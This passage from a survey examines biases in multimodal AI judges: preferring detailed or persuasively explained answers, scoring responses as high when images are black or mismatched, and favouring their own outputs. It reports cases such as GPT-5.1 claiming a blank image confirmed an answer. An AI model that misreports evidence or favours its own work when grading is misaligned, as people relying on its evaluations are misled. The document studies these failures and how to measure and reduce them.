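Zou and colleagues reply to the idea that judges simply can't see well enough mainly by citing cases like the park bench, in which the model answers the question correctly and then picks the wrong candidate. In another, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B answered that a motorcyclist's cigarette was in his mouth, but as a judge it preferred a longer answer that put the cigarette in his right hand. Phi-4-multimodal described a laptop as black, then preferred a caption that called it silver.

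In some of these cases, the judge may have failed to detect the error in the detailed answer. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly read the text at the top of the left page of an open book. As a judge, it preferred a long answer that placed this text on the right page, and its explanation repeated the wrong location as though the text were visible there. The detailed answer seems to have changed the model's description of the image. A model that answers a question correctly in one call may not have the same answer available when it judges in another.

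*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how common the problem is in two small open judges. Each pair contained a correct response and a copy with one visual attribute changed, such as a colour or a number. When a judge preferred the altered copy, the researchers asked it directly about that attribute. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged 30.5% of pairs, and in more than half of those (16.4% of all pairs) it answered the direct question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, the figures were 23.5% and 14.1%.

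This supports the claim that judges don't use all of their visual ability, but a preference for informative answers can't explain most of the errors, because the two responses in these pairs contained about the same amount of detail. A judge may fail to check a fluent claim even when the alternative is equally detailed.

### Explanations attached to the same answer

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges by changing the text supporting an answer but not the answer itself. They collected 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with one proposed answer, of which 96 were wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judges rated each answer on a four-step scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, first without an explanation and then with one written by GPT-5.4 mini. Because there was no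 second candidate answer, the results aren't directly comparable with those on informativeness bias.

The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when a plain justification accompanied the answer. The step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer had a similar effect, as did arguments that deliberately used persuasion techniques.

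The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. They had become more willing to accept answers in general, without a clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Accepting more right answers nearly offset accepting more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. As with informativeness bias, the effect on accuracy depends on the proportion of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers had been wrong, the same changes in rejection rates would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points under plain justifications.

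Two controls help separate length from content. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when the added text resembled an explanation but contained nothing specific to the question, and much more likely to reject it when the reasoning came from a different question. Added length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The judges responded to whether the text supported the answer, but often failed to check that support against the image.

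Plain justifications affected newer models differently. GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. Explanations did mislead Luna on a second dataset about locating objects, though. The eight open models' rejection rates fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when no explanation was attached, and 77% when a persuasive one was. This drop is smaller than on the harder questions, which suggests that accurate vision makes judges less susceptible to persuasive explanations but doesn't fully protect them.

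### Correcting for length and detail

The easiest remedy is to instruct the judge to ignore length, but prompts with this instruction usually also include one to reward detail. The judge's preference for detail in the park-bench case is still a bias, because the human raters had the same criteria and chose the truthful answer. A developer who wants factual errors to outweigh extra detail should say so explicitly in the prompt, since a plain list of criteria doesn't rank them.

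Rankings of systems can be statistically corrected for style. *VisionArena* (2024), which ranks models by users' votes on answers about images, adds style features such as length and the number of headings to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form, the probability that A beats B becomes σ(strength of A − strength of B + β × difference in style), where β is estimated from the votes. Two models can then be compared as if they wrote in the same style. The correction changed rankings most for image captioning, and some models with unusually long outputs dropped sharply. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that in text evaluation, a length correction to the AlpacaEval benchmark raised its agreement with a large human-voted leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98.

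Correcting for length matters less when no system is much wordier than the others. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every audio judge tested preferred the longer of two equally rated spoken responses, but the ranking of systems barely changed. Developers who use individual verdicts as training labels need those verdicts fixed, which the correction does not do.

Zou and colleagues first tried to improve individual verdicts by having the judge answer the question itself and then compare both candidates with its answer. This improved verdicts on misleading pairs but worsened them on aligned ones, because the judge's answer was often short. For example, when a candidate correctly mentioned where some road signs stood, the judge treated the location as unsupported because its own answer omitted it. Cai and colleagues tested a related instruction, to answer before judging, on ten judges. It increased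 the rejection of wrong answers by 13% relative to explanations alone. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased it by 25%, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one model to a loss of 1 point for another.

Zou and colleagues' main remedy, BIRCH, builds a reference answer from the candidates. First, the judge checks each candidate against the image, corrects mistakes, and removes claims that the image can't support, with a note explaining the removal. If a candidate calls an aeroplane a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show which model it is, the revised version calls it a commercial airliner and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed. Next, the judge merges the two revised answers into one, called the anchor. Finally, it compares the original candidates with the anchor and the image, and picks the better candidate. Because the anchor keeps every valid detail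 from both candidates, the judge should be less likely to reject a true statement merely because the reference omits it.

These are the results for GPT-4o on the first benchmark:

| Method | All pairs (%) | Aligned pairs (%) | Misleading pairs (%) | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

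With its own answer as a reference, GPT-4o chose the more informative candidate less often, both when that candidate was right and when it was wrong. The gap between the two rates grew only from 11.6 to 12.5 points, so GPT-4o became hardly any better at telling when the detail was right. BIRCH raised the gap to 35.4 points, so it made the judge better at separating true detail from false, which is more valuable than making it distrust detail in general.

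Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o scored below chance on misleading pairs, at 45.3%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 52.0%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of aligned and misleading pairs, GPT-4o would score about 68% with BIRCH, compared with 56% under the standard prompt. Weaker models gained less overall because the method relies on the judge to find the errors. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose only from 56.2% to 59.5%.

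BIRCH uses one extra call to generate both the corrections and the anchor, which roughly doubles the running time. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one GPU, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. Judging each pair again with the candidates swapped would bring the total to three calls if the judge reused the same anchor.

The method can fail at either stage. In one case, the candidate answers gave different figures for the likes on a TikTok star's content, 5,200 million and 5.2 million. The judge copied the wrong figure into the anchor, which the final prompt then presented as "a reliable and accurate reference answer". In another case, the question was what filled a balloon. The anchor was correct, but the judge preferred a more detailed answer that never said what was inside.

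## Scoring without using the image or the question

A judge that can read an image may still base its verdict on the text, because the text often suggests an answer by itself. Models learn from their training data which statements usually go together, and they can rely on these expectations, known as language priors, instead of the image. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang et al., 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to read a labelled diagram of a neuron. The model reasoned that the myelin sheath is typically found around the axon and answered "axon", although the labels showed a different answer.

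Stronger models also have such priors. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on visual benchmarks without the images. The models often described an image they had never received and reasoned from that description. On every benchmark, each model reached more than half of its normal accuracy from the text alone. Some of that accuracy probably comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

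A judge has even more text to rely on, because the response already makes claims about the image. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models tend to follow the text when it contradicts the accompanying image, and that open models do so more than proprietary ones. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text more often when it was wrong (29%) than when it was right (13%).

An experiment in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that judges rely on flaws in the writing to find bad responses. When an altered response contained both a false visual claim and faulty reasoning, the untrained judges preferred the correct response more than 80% of the time. When only the visual claim was false, their accuracy fell by more than ten points.

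### Attention to text and to images

Wu and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside the models. A multimodal model splits its input into tokens, which are small pieces of text or image. For each token it writes, it gives the input tokens attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each. The researchers' main measure compares the average weight of a text token with that of an image token:

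Modality Dominance Index = (attention to text ÷ number of text tokens) / (attention to image ÷ number of image tokens)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index rose from 2.26 in the first two layers to 33.10 in the last two. Images averaged 3,584 tokens and the text about 119. The researchers attribute the imbalance partly to dilution, in which attention spreads thinly over many image tokens with overlapping content. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens in other kinds of input, which adds length but no information. Repeating audio tokens ten times raised the index in the last layers from 1.16 to 8.70.

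A model with a high index can still use the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's last layers, the image tokens together still received 54% of the attention. In another test, Wu and colleagues sorted exam questions by the index for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10% in the fifth of questions with the highest index, and raised it from 15% to 20% in the fifth with the lowest. They conclude that the model gives images too little attention where it needs them most. But the image helped most where each of its tokens got the least attention, so the index is a poor guide to how much the model uses the image.

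Wu and colleagues' attempt to correct the imbalance supports the same conclusion. Discarding 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens at random cut the index from 15.63 to 3.49, and accuracy fell from 33.2% to 30.3%. Keeping the most relevant tenth gave almost the same index, 3.46, but an accuracy of 33.7%, so accuracy depended on which tokens remained. They also caution that attention is not a causal measure. Testing whether a judge uses its inputs therefore requires changing the inputs and seeing whether the score changes.

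### Nine changes to the input

Lee and colleagues designed MM-JudgeBias to do this systematically and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, each with a question, an image and a response, except for one set that starts from text-only tasks. The images come from 29 existing benchmarks and include photographs, charts, tables, app screens, medical scans and exam problems.

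The researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer without the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ranked three candidate questions per image, then human reviewers picked the best one and rejected it if it could be answered from the text alone. To vary the quality of the responses, the researchers generated them with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The judge scores the same response twice from 1 to 10, once with the original inputs and once after one of nine changes to them. Each change has about 200 samples and belongs to one of three groups. Integrality covers missing inputs, congruity covers mismatched ones, and robustness covers changes that shouldn't affect the score. The table gives the average result for each, on scales where 1 is best.

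| Group | Change | Score should | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrality | Black image replaces the picture | Fall | 0.287 |
| Integrality | Question left empty | Fall | 0.317 |
| Integrality | Black image and empty question | Fall | 0.547 |
| Congruity | Question from another sample | Fall | 0.976 |
| Congruity | Image from another sample | Fall | 0.516 |
| Robustness | Caption of the image added to the question | Stay | 0.856 |
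| Robustness | Unrelated image added to a text-only task | Stay | 0.905 |
| Robustness | Image rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered | Stay | 0.835 |
| Robustness | Keywords or the question printed on the image | Stay | 0.874 |

The first five rows use Bias-Deviation and the last four use Bias-Conformity. If y is the original score, ŷ the score after the change and S the top of the scale, the formulas are:

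Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), leaving out samples with y = 1

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y)

A fall from 9 to 7 therefore gives a deviation of 2/8 = 0.25, and a fall from 9 to 8 after a harmless change gives a conformity of 0.875.

The deviation caused by a one-point drop depends on the starting score. A fall from 10 to 9 gives a deviation of 0.11, while a fall from 3 to 2 gives 0.5. Judges that score the original responses harshly can therefore get a high deviation from small changes.

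### Wrong questions and missing images

Judges almost always lowered their scores sharply when the question didn't match the response, with an average deviation of 0.976. They were much less reliable when the image didn't match (0.516) or was black (0.287). For a response that originally scored 9, a deviation of 0.287 means a fall to about 6.7. The same average could also occur if a few scores fell sharply and most stayed the same.

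One likely reason for the contrast is that a judge can find a wrong question by comparing two pieces of text, whereas finding a wrong image requires comparing text with a picture. Neglect of the image doesn't explain why judges also overlooked an empty question (0.317). Judges appear to be better at noticing a contradiction than noticing that something is missing, and a response such as "The tag on the shirt indicates the size as M" makes it easy to guess what the question was.

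Lee and colleagues tested 26 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, and the averages above cover all 30 configurations. These are the deviations for eleven of them, with the average over all nine changes in the last column:

| Judge | Black image | Empty question | Both | Wrong image | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.535 | 0.978 | 0.904 | 0.869 |
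| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.838 | 0.973 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.266 | 0.913 | 0.622 | 0.738 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.596 | 0.337 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.628 |
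| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.570 |

These models differed widely from one leading developer to another, though the newest date from late 2025 and later versions may behave differently. Based on average deviations, replacing the image with a black one would lower a response that started at 9 to about 1.7 with Gemini 3 Pro, but only to about 7.5 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was hardly stricter when the question was missing too, although its perfect 1.0 on wrong questions shows that it could lower a score sharply.

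In one sample, the task is to add numbers along a spiral, restarting the sum after every 5. The response says that 1, 2 and 3 come right after the last 5, which makes 6. GPT-5.1 gave this response 10 out of 10 both with the drawing and with a black image. With the black image, its feedback still claimed that the spiral in the image confirmed the sequence. This is the behaviour that *MIRAGE* describes, but here it occurs in a judge, and the supposed visual evidence probably came from the response.

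In another failure, the question was about the budget in a financial report, and the original image had been replaced with one of elephants. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote that the picture was unrelated and contained no financial data, but decided that this didn't affect whether the response had completed the task. Better vision would not have helped, because the judge recognised the elephants.

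The overall averages make weak judges look better than they are. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 on the five deviation tests and 1 on the four conformity tests, for an average of 0.44. If it also caught wrong questions, which doesn't require the image, it would average 0.56, close to the 0.57 that GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored.

### How steady are the scores?

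Random error affects both measures. Suppose a judge ignores the image and scores a response 8 or 9 with equal probability each time. Its score falls from 9 to 8 in a quarter of cases, and because the formula doesn't subtract rises, its deviation is about 0.03 instead of zero. Its conformity is about 0.93, although it hasn't responded to the change. Lee and colleagues report a variance between runs of GPT-4.1 mini about twice that of this judge, so the model's deviation of 0.049 on black images may be entirely noise. Conformity scores around 0.9 may also be mostly noise.

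LLaVA-Critic-7B is an exception because its scores didn't vary between runs. Its conformity of 0.824 when a caption was added to the question therefore reflects a real effect of the caption.

Some of the supposedly harmless changes may also justify a different score. The image changes include mirroring and turning the picture upside down. One published sample asks for the slope of a line between two points, and mirroring the picture would reverse the sign of the answer. Another sample asks about a table of singers, but the added caption, which was meant to be redundant, describes a man in a café. It is unclear how common such cases are, but they make the robustness results harder to interpret.

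An irrelevant image is a cleaner test, since human reviewers confirmed that all 197 of the added images had nothing to do with their tasks. To separate the effect of an image's content from that of its presence, Lee and colleagues also added a blank image to the text-only tasks. LLaVA-Critic-7B's conformity was 0.971 with the blank image and 0.953 with the unrelated one. GPT-5 mini's was practically the same with both, at 0.9483 and 0.9477. The researchers concluded that irrelevant content interferes with judging, but this depends on the model. Irrelevant images affected Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning more, with a conformity of 0.814, although it was among the best at detecting wrong images. Irrelevant images also changed verdicts in Omar and colleagues' idiom-labelling experiment, so supplying an image that a task doesn't need carries some risk.

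MM-JudgeBias also includes smaller checks of three biases known from text judges. For position bias, five judges compared two good responses to each of 200 questions in both orders, and their consistency varied widely. For verbosity bias, the researchers padded responses with filler that kept the meaning. Padding swayed the judges more than order did, and some strongly favoured the padded version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Zhao and colleagues' padding test, but they are newer models.

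To test for self-enhancement bias, Lee and colleagues compared the average scores that the three models that wrote the responses gave to their own responses and to each other's. The models tended to score their own more favourably. This is weak evidence of bias, because the comparison has no independent measure of which model's responses were better.

### Reasoning, size and training

Reasoning before the verdict usually helped. With reasoning, deviation on black images rose from 0.113 to 0.391 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.445 to 0.556 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.278 to 0.291). The small Qwen3-VL model did worse in its version trained for reasoning, which scored 0.177 on black images, compared with 0.336 for the ordinary version, and 0.412 compared with 0.913 when the question was missing as well. The two versions had different training, so the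 gap may not come from the reasoning itself. GPT-5.1 and o3 did poorly even at high reasoning effort, so a developer can't assume that a reasoning model uses the image.

Model size had little effect on responses to black images. In the InternVL3.5 family, deviation was 0.099 at 8 billion parameters, 0.137 at 14 billion and 0.073 at 30 billion. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was 0.141 at 7 billion and 0.082 at 72 billion. LLaVA-Critic-72B was steadier than the 7-billion version on all four harmless changes, but it reacted less to missing and mismatched images. Its scores also varied less from sample to sample, which makes conformity easier to achieve and deviation harder.

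Training models specifically as judges didn't solve the problem either. LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision, two families of open models trained to evaluate responses, had overall averages between 0.540 and 0.647. Lee and colleagues think the base models would score lower, but their results don't include them. Ordinary training examples for judges seldom require noticing that an image is missing or wrong, so it's not surprising that the models don't learn to do it.

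Training aimed at visual errors may work better. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* took about 3,000 correct responses and made two bad copies of each. One copy changed a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, and the other also damaged the reasoning. It then rewarded a judge for ranking the correct response first, the copy with only the visual error second and the copy with both flaws last. This ordering trains the judge to rank a well-argued response lower for a visual error alone.

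After this training, Flex-Judge-VL-7B chose the correct response over the visually altered copy in 85.7% of pairs, up from 76.6%. The share of pairs it judged wrongly despite giving the right visual fact when asked directly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. But the test used the same kind of alteration as the training, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise such edits.

The benefit for general scoring was smaller. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training samples per method, training on ordinary preference pairs raised the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454, and training on pairs with visual alterations raised it to 0.458. Most of the improvement therefore came from preference training itself rather than from the visual alterations. Rewarding the judge for ranking all three responses, instead of comparing two at a time, raised the correlation to 0.476.

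### Is a black image a fair test?

A critic could say that a black image is unnatural and that no score is correct when the evidence is missing. A judge that must still give a number may treat the image as having failed to load and score the response leniently. On this view, the test measures how a judge handles broken inputs rather than how it evaluates normal ones.

Lee and colleagues tested this by letting three judges answer "N/A" when they couldn't evaluate a response. The scores changed little overall when they were recalculated without the "N/A" answers, but this discards the cases in which the judge recognised the problem. The last column below instead combines their figures so that each "N/A" counts as the largest possible drop.

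| Judge | Missing | Deviation, score required | Abstained (%) | Deviation, abstention counts as full drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Image | 0.111 | 8.8 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Image | 0.179 | 16.1 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Image | 0.238 | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini | Image and question | 0.337 | 87.3 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Image and question | 0.410 | 95.6 | 0.96 |
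| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Image and question | 0.420 | 20.1 | 0.39 |

When samples had neither an image nor a question, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL identified them as impossible to judge and gave high scores mainly because the prompt required a number. This explanation partly holds for empty questions, on which GPT-5 mini abstained 52% of the time. It does not hold when only the image was blacked out. The judges were explicitly allowed to abstain but did so in at most 16% of these cases, although human reviewers had selected the questions because they required the image.

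GPT-5 mini and o4-mini also had trouble with wrong images, which are ordinary pictures rather than black rectangles. Their deviations on these images were 0.185 and 0.184, respectively. When GPT-5 mini could abstain, it did so on only 4% of wrong images.

Even so, a low deviation doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image when the right one is present. The judge may use the image when it can and rely on the text when it can't. Similarly, in the image-removal test on pairs, a judge may use the image without becoming more accurate. A low deviation does show that the judge will give high scores without evidence. In a large labelling run, a fault that drops or mixes up images could go unnoticed because the scores would still look normal.

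### Prompts that force inspection

The prompt may partly explain these failures. The default prompt in MM-JudgeBias states that the judge will receive an image, but calls for an assessment "strictly based on how well it follows the given instruction", without any instruction to check the response against the image. The judge that accepted the budget answer alongside a photograph of elephants gave almost exactly this criterion as its reason. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.912 on black images with the same wording.

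Lee and colleagues tried two stronger prompts on the three judges from the abstention test. The simpler one requires the judge to examine the image, the question and the response before writing feedback. The structured one requires the judge to break the question into separate requirements, decide which depend on the image, and check each requirement before giving a score. The table shows the results for two of the judges.

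| Judge and prompt | Black image | Both missing | Wrong image | Wrong question | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, default | 0.111 | 0.337 | 0.183 | 0.995 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5 mini, simple | 0.225 | 0.414 | 0.315 | 0.981 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5 mini, structured | 0.372 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.852 | 0.645 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, default | 0.238 | 0.420 | 0.452 | 0.958 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, simple | 0.172 | 0.416 | 0.367 | 0.965 | 0.600 |
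| LLaVA-Critic-7B, structured | 0.453 | 0.630 | 0.572 | 0.946 | 0.653 |

The structured prompt more than tripled GPT-5 mini's deviation on black images and doubled it on wrong ones. The simple prompt also helped GPT-5 mini but made LLaVA-Critic-7B worse, perhaps because a model trained on a fixed style of judging prompt follows new instructions less well. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gained most overall, rising from 0.660 to 0.694 with the simple prompt and 0.726 with the structured one. It reached 0.628 on wrong images with the structured prompt, but the size of that gain is uncertain because Lee and colleagues give the starting value as 0.529 in one table and 0.214 in another, apparently because they swapped it with the value for empty questions.

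Neither prompt helped GPT-5 mini with an empty question, where its deviation fell from 0.222 to 0.208 with the simple prompt and to 0.186 with the structured one. The structured prompt also made it less sensitive to wrong questions, which it had caught almost perfectly before. This may be because a judge checking a long list of requirements gives partial credit for some of them even when the response answers a different question.

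Closer inspection can also make a judge overreact to harmless changes. With the structured prompt, GPT-5 mini's average conformity fell from 0.916 to 0.889. LLaVA-Critic-7B's conformity when text appeared on the image fell from 0.864 to 0.735. A developer whose images contain captions, watermarks or other text would need to weigh that loss against the better detection of missing images.

Describing in the prompt what each score from 1 to 10 means had less effect than asking for inspection. The descriptions changed the overall average from 0.612 to 0.609 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.674 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.647 to 0.631 for LLaVA-Critic. Differences in how judges read the scale therefore don't fully explain the low deviations.

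The choice of judge mattered more than the wording of the prompt. With the structured prompt, GPT-5 mini still reached only 0.372 on black images, less than half of what Gemini 3 Pro scored with the default prompt. A developer can run the same test before using a judge by having it score a few hundred responses with their original images, with black images, and with images from other samples. The test needs no human labels and uses the exact prompt and model that will produce the verdicts.

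## Favouring a judge's own outputs and those of related models

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weaker model's 80% of the time, the cause may be bias, better answers or both. The test by Lee and colleagues, in which three models rated their own responses more favourably, did not separate these causes. To do that, researchers need a separate measure of how good the answers are. They have tried answer keys, human raters and other models, all of which have weaknesses.

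### Questions with a known answer

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, so that a program could check every answer. Eleven text models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

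These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong where a weaker one is right. Suppose that in 100 pairs with only one right answer, the judge wrote the right one in 95. If it chooses itself in all 95 and in four of the other five, then 95 of its 99 self-choices (96%) are correct, although it also chooses itself in 80% of the pairs where the other model was right. Such a judge will rank weak competitors fairly well, but it will miss most of its own mistakes.

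A judge may choose its own wrong answer over a right one without favouring itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's, kept the right answer the same, and measured how the judge's vote changed.

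On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 54.1%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, but this result rests on only 20 cases. Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers 28.3%, about 2 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found with earlier methods exceeded the control.

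The control may also remove some real bias. If a judge overrates a certain style and the other models write in that style, the judge will overrate the substitute as well, and the subtraction cancels the effect. The 10.4% therefore estimates how much a judge favours its own text in particular, excluding any favour it shows to similar text by other models.

The two studies also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

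### Preferring familiar text

Judges usually don't know who wrote an answer, so researchers have looked for something in the text that could produce self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how unlikely the model finds the whole text:

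Perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Low perplexity means that a text is close to what the model would have written. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity, so a judge that overrates such text will overrate its own answers.

To test this, the researchers took pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on and grouped them by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the judge. Four of the six judges they could measure favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For most judges, the preference for lower-perplexity text was about the same in both groups, so it made little further difference whether the judge had written one of the answers.

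However, familiarity doesn't always lead to self-preference. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which showed the largest self-preference in their study. Newer Llama models also favoured familiar text, but the researchers had no human votes on those models' own answers.

A rival explanation is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that self-preference rises with a model's ability to identify its own text. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model could use low perplexity to recognise its own text.

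### Human ratings as the standard

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

Self-preference = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (94.5%) where people preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs (42.4%) where they preferred the other answer, a difference of 52.0 percentage points.

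As with informativeness bias, errors in the human labels can inflate this figure. If voters had picked the wrong answer at random in 5% of all pairs, about 103 of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a perfect judge would have a measured self-preference of about 0.36. GPT-4's figure is higher, but voter errors could account for much of it.

*Play Favorites*, by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), uses human scores in a regression instead. Without a term for the criterion being scored, the model is:

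Judge's score = baseline + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

Here γ is the judge's preference for its own outputs and λ is its preference for outputs from its model family. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 would get 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

In one study, nine text models answered 596 prompts and scored their own and one another's answers, and three people rated each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from related models.

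Noisy human scores are a problem here too. Agreement among the raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. When human scores measure quality poorly, the regression can't fully adjust for quality, so a model with better answers may appear to favour itself.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of text judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a generator's outputs than people do, then subtracts the corresponding excess for six control judges. The difference was positive for most pairs in which the generator was the judge itself or a related model.

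Other recent results are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 text models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Several of the 20 could easily tell good answers from poor ones but still favoured their own. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, leading models graded responses from their own and other families, and the researchers saw no strong sign that the models were more lenient towards their own.

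### Twelve models score one another

The largest study of self-preference in multimodal judges uses the other judges as its standard. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, call their method Philautia-Eval, and it has three steps:

1. Twelve models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, which gives 54,000 captions.
2. Each model scores every caption, once with ten human-written captions of the same image as references and once without them. The prompt asks for a score from 0 to 100. The researchers average the scores for each pairing of judge and generator, which gives a 12-by-12 matrix for each setting.
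3. They standardise the matrix, first by judge and then by generator. To standardise a set of numbers, one subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation.

Standardising by judge removes differences in leniency, which were large. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 82, while Molmo-7B-D gave 49. Standardising by generator removes differences in caption quality, as rated by the judges. Each cell then measures how much a judge favours a generator compared with the other judges. The cell in which a model judges its own captions gives its philautia score, named after a Greek word for self-love.

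An invented example has three models. Each cell shows the average score, the value after standardising by judge, and the final value.

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 70 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 40 → 0 → −1.41 |
| B | 80 → 0 → 0.71 | 60 → 0 → **0.71** | 30 → −1.22 → −1.41 |
| C | 70 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 50 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 50 → 1.22 → **1.41** |

Judge A's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 8.16, so its 90 becomes 1.22. The first row is then 1.22, 1.22 and 0, with an average of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so the first 1.22 becomes 0.71.

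Model A gives its own captions a score of 90 and model C gives its own only 50, yet C has the higher philautia (self-preference) score. Judge B also ranks A's captions first, which supports A's high score. C gives low scores in general but ranks its own captions first, while both other judges rank them last.

The example also shows a flaw in the method. A and B agree completely after the first step, so neither favours itself compared with the other, but both have a positive score because C pushed their captions down when it put its own first. The effect is weaker with more models. If eleven of twelve judges agreed perfectly and one favoured itself, each of the eleven would score 0.30. The effect could be stronger if several judges favoured themselves.

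### What the scores show

All twelve models had positive scores in both settings. These are the results for eleven of them:

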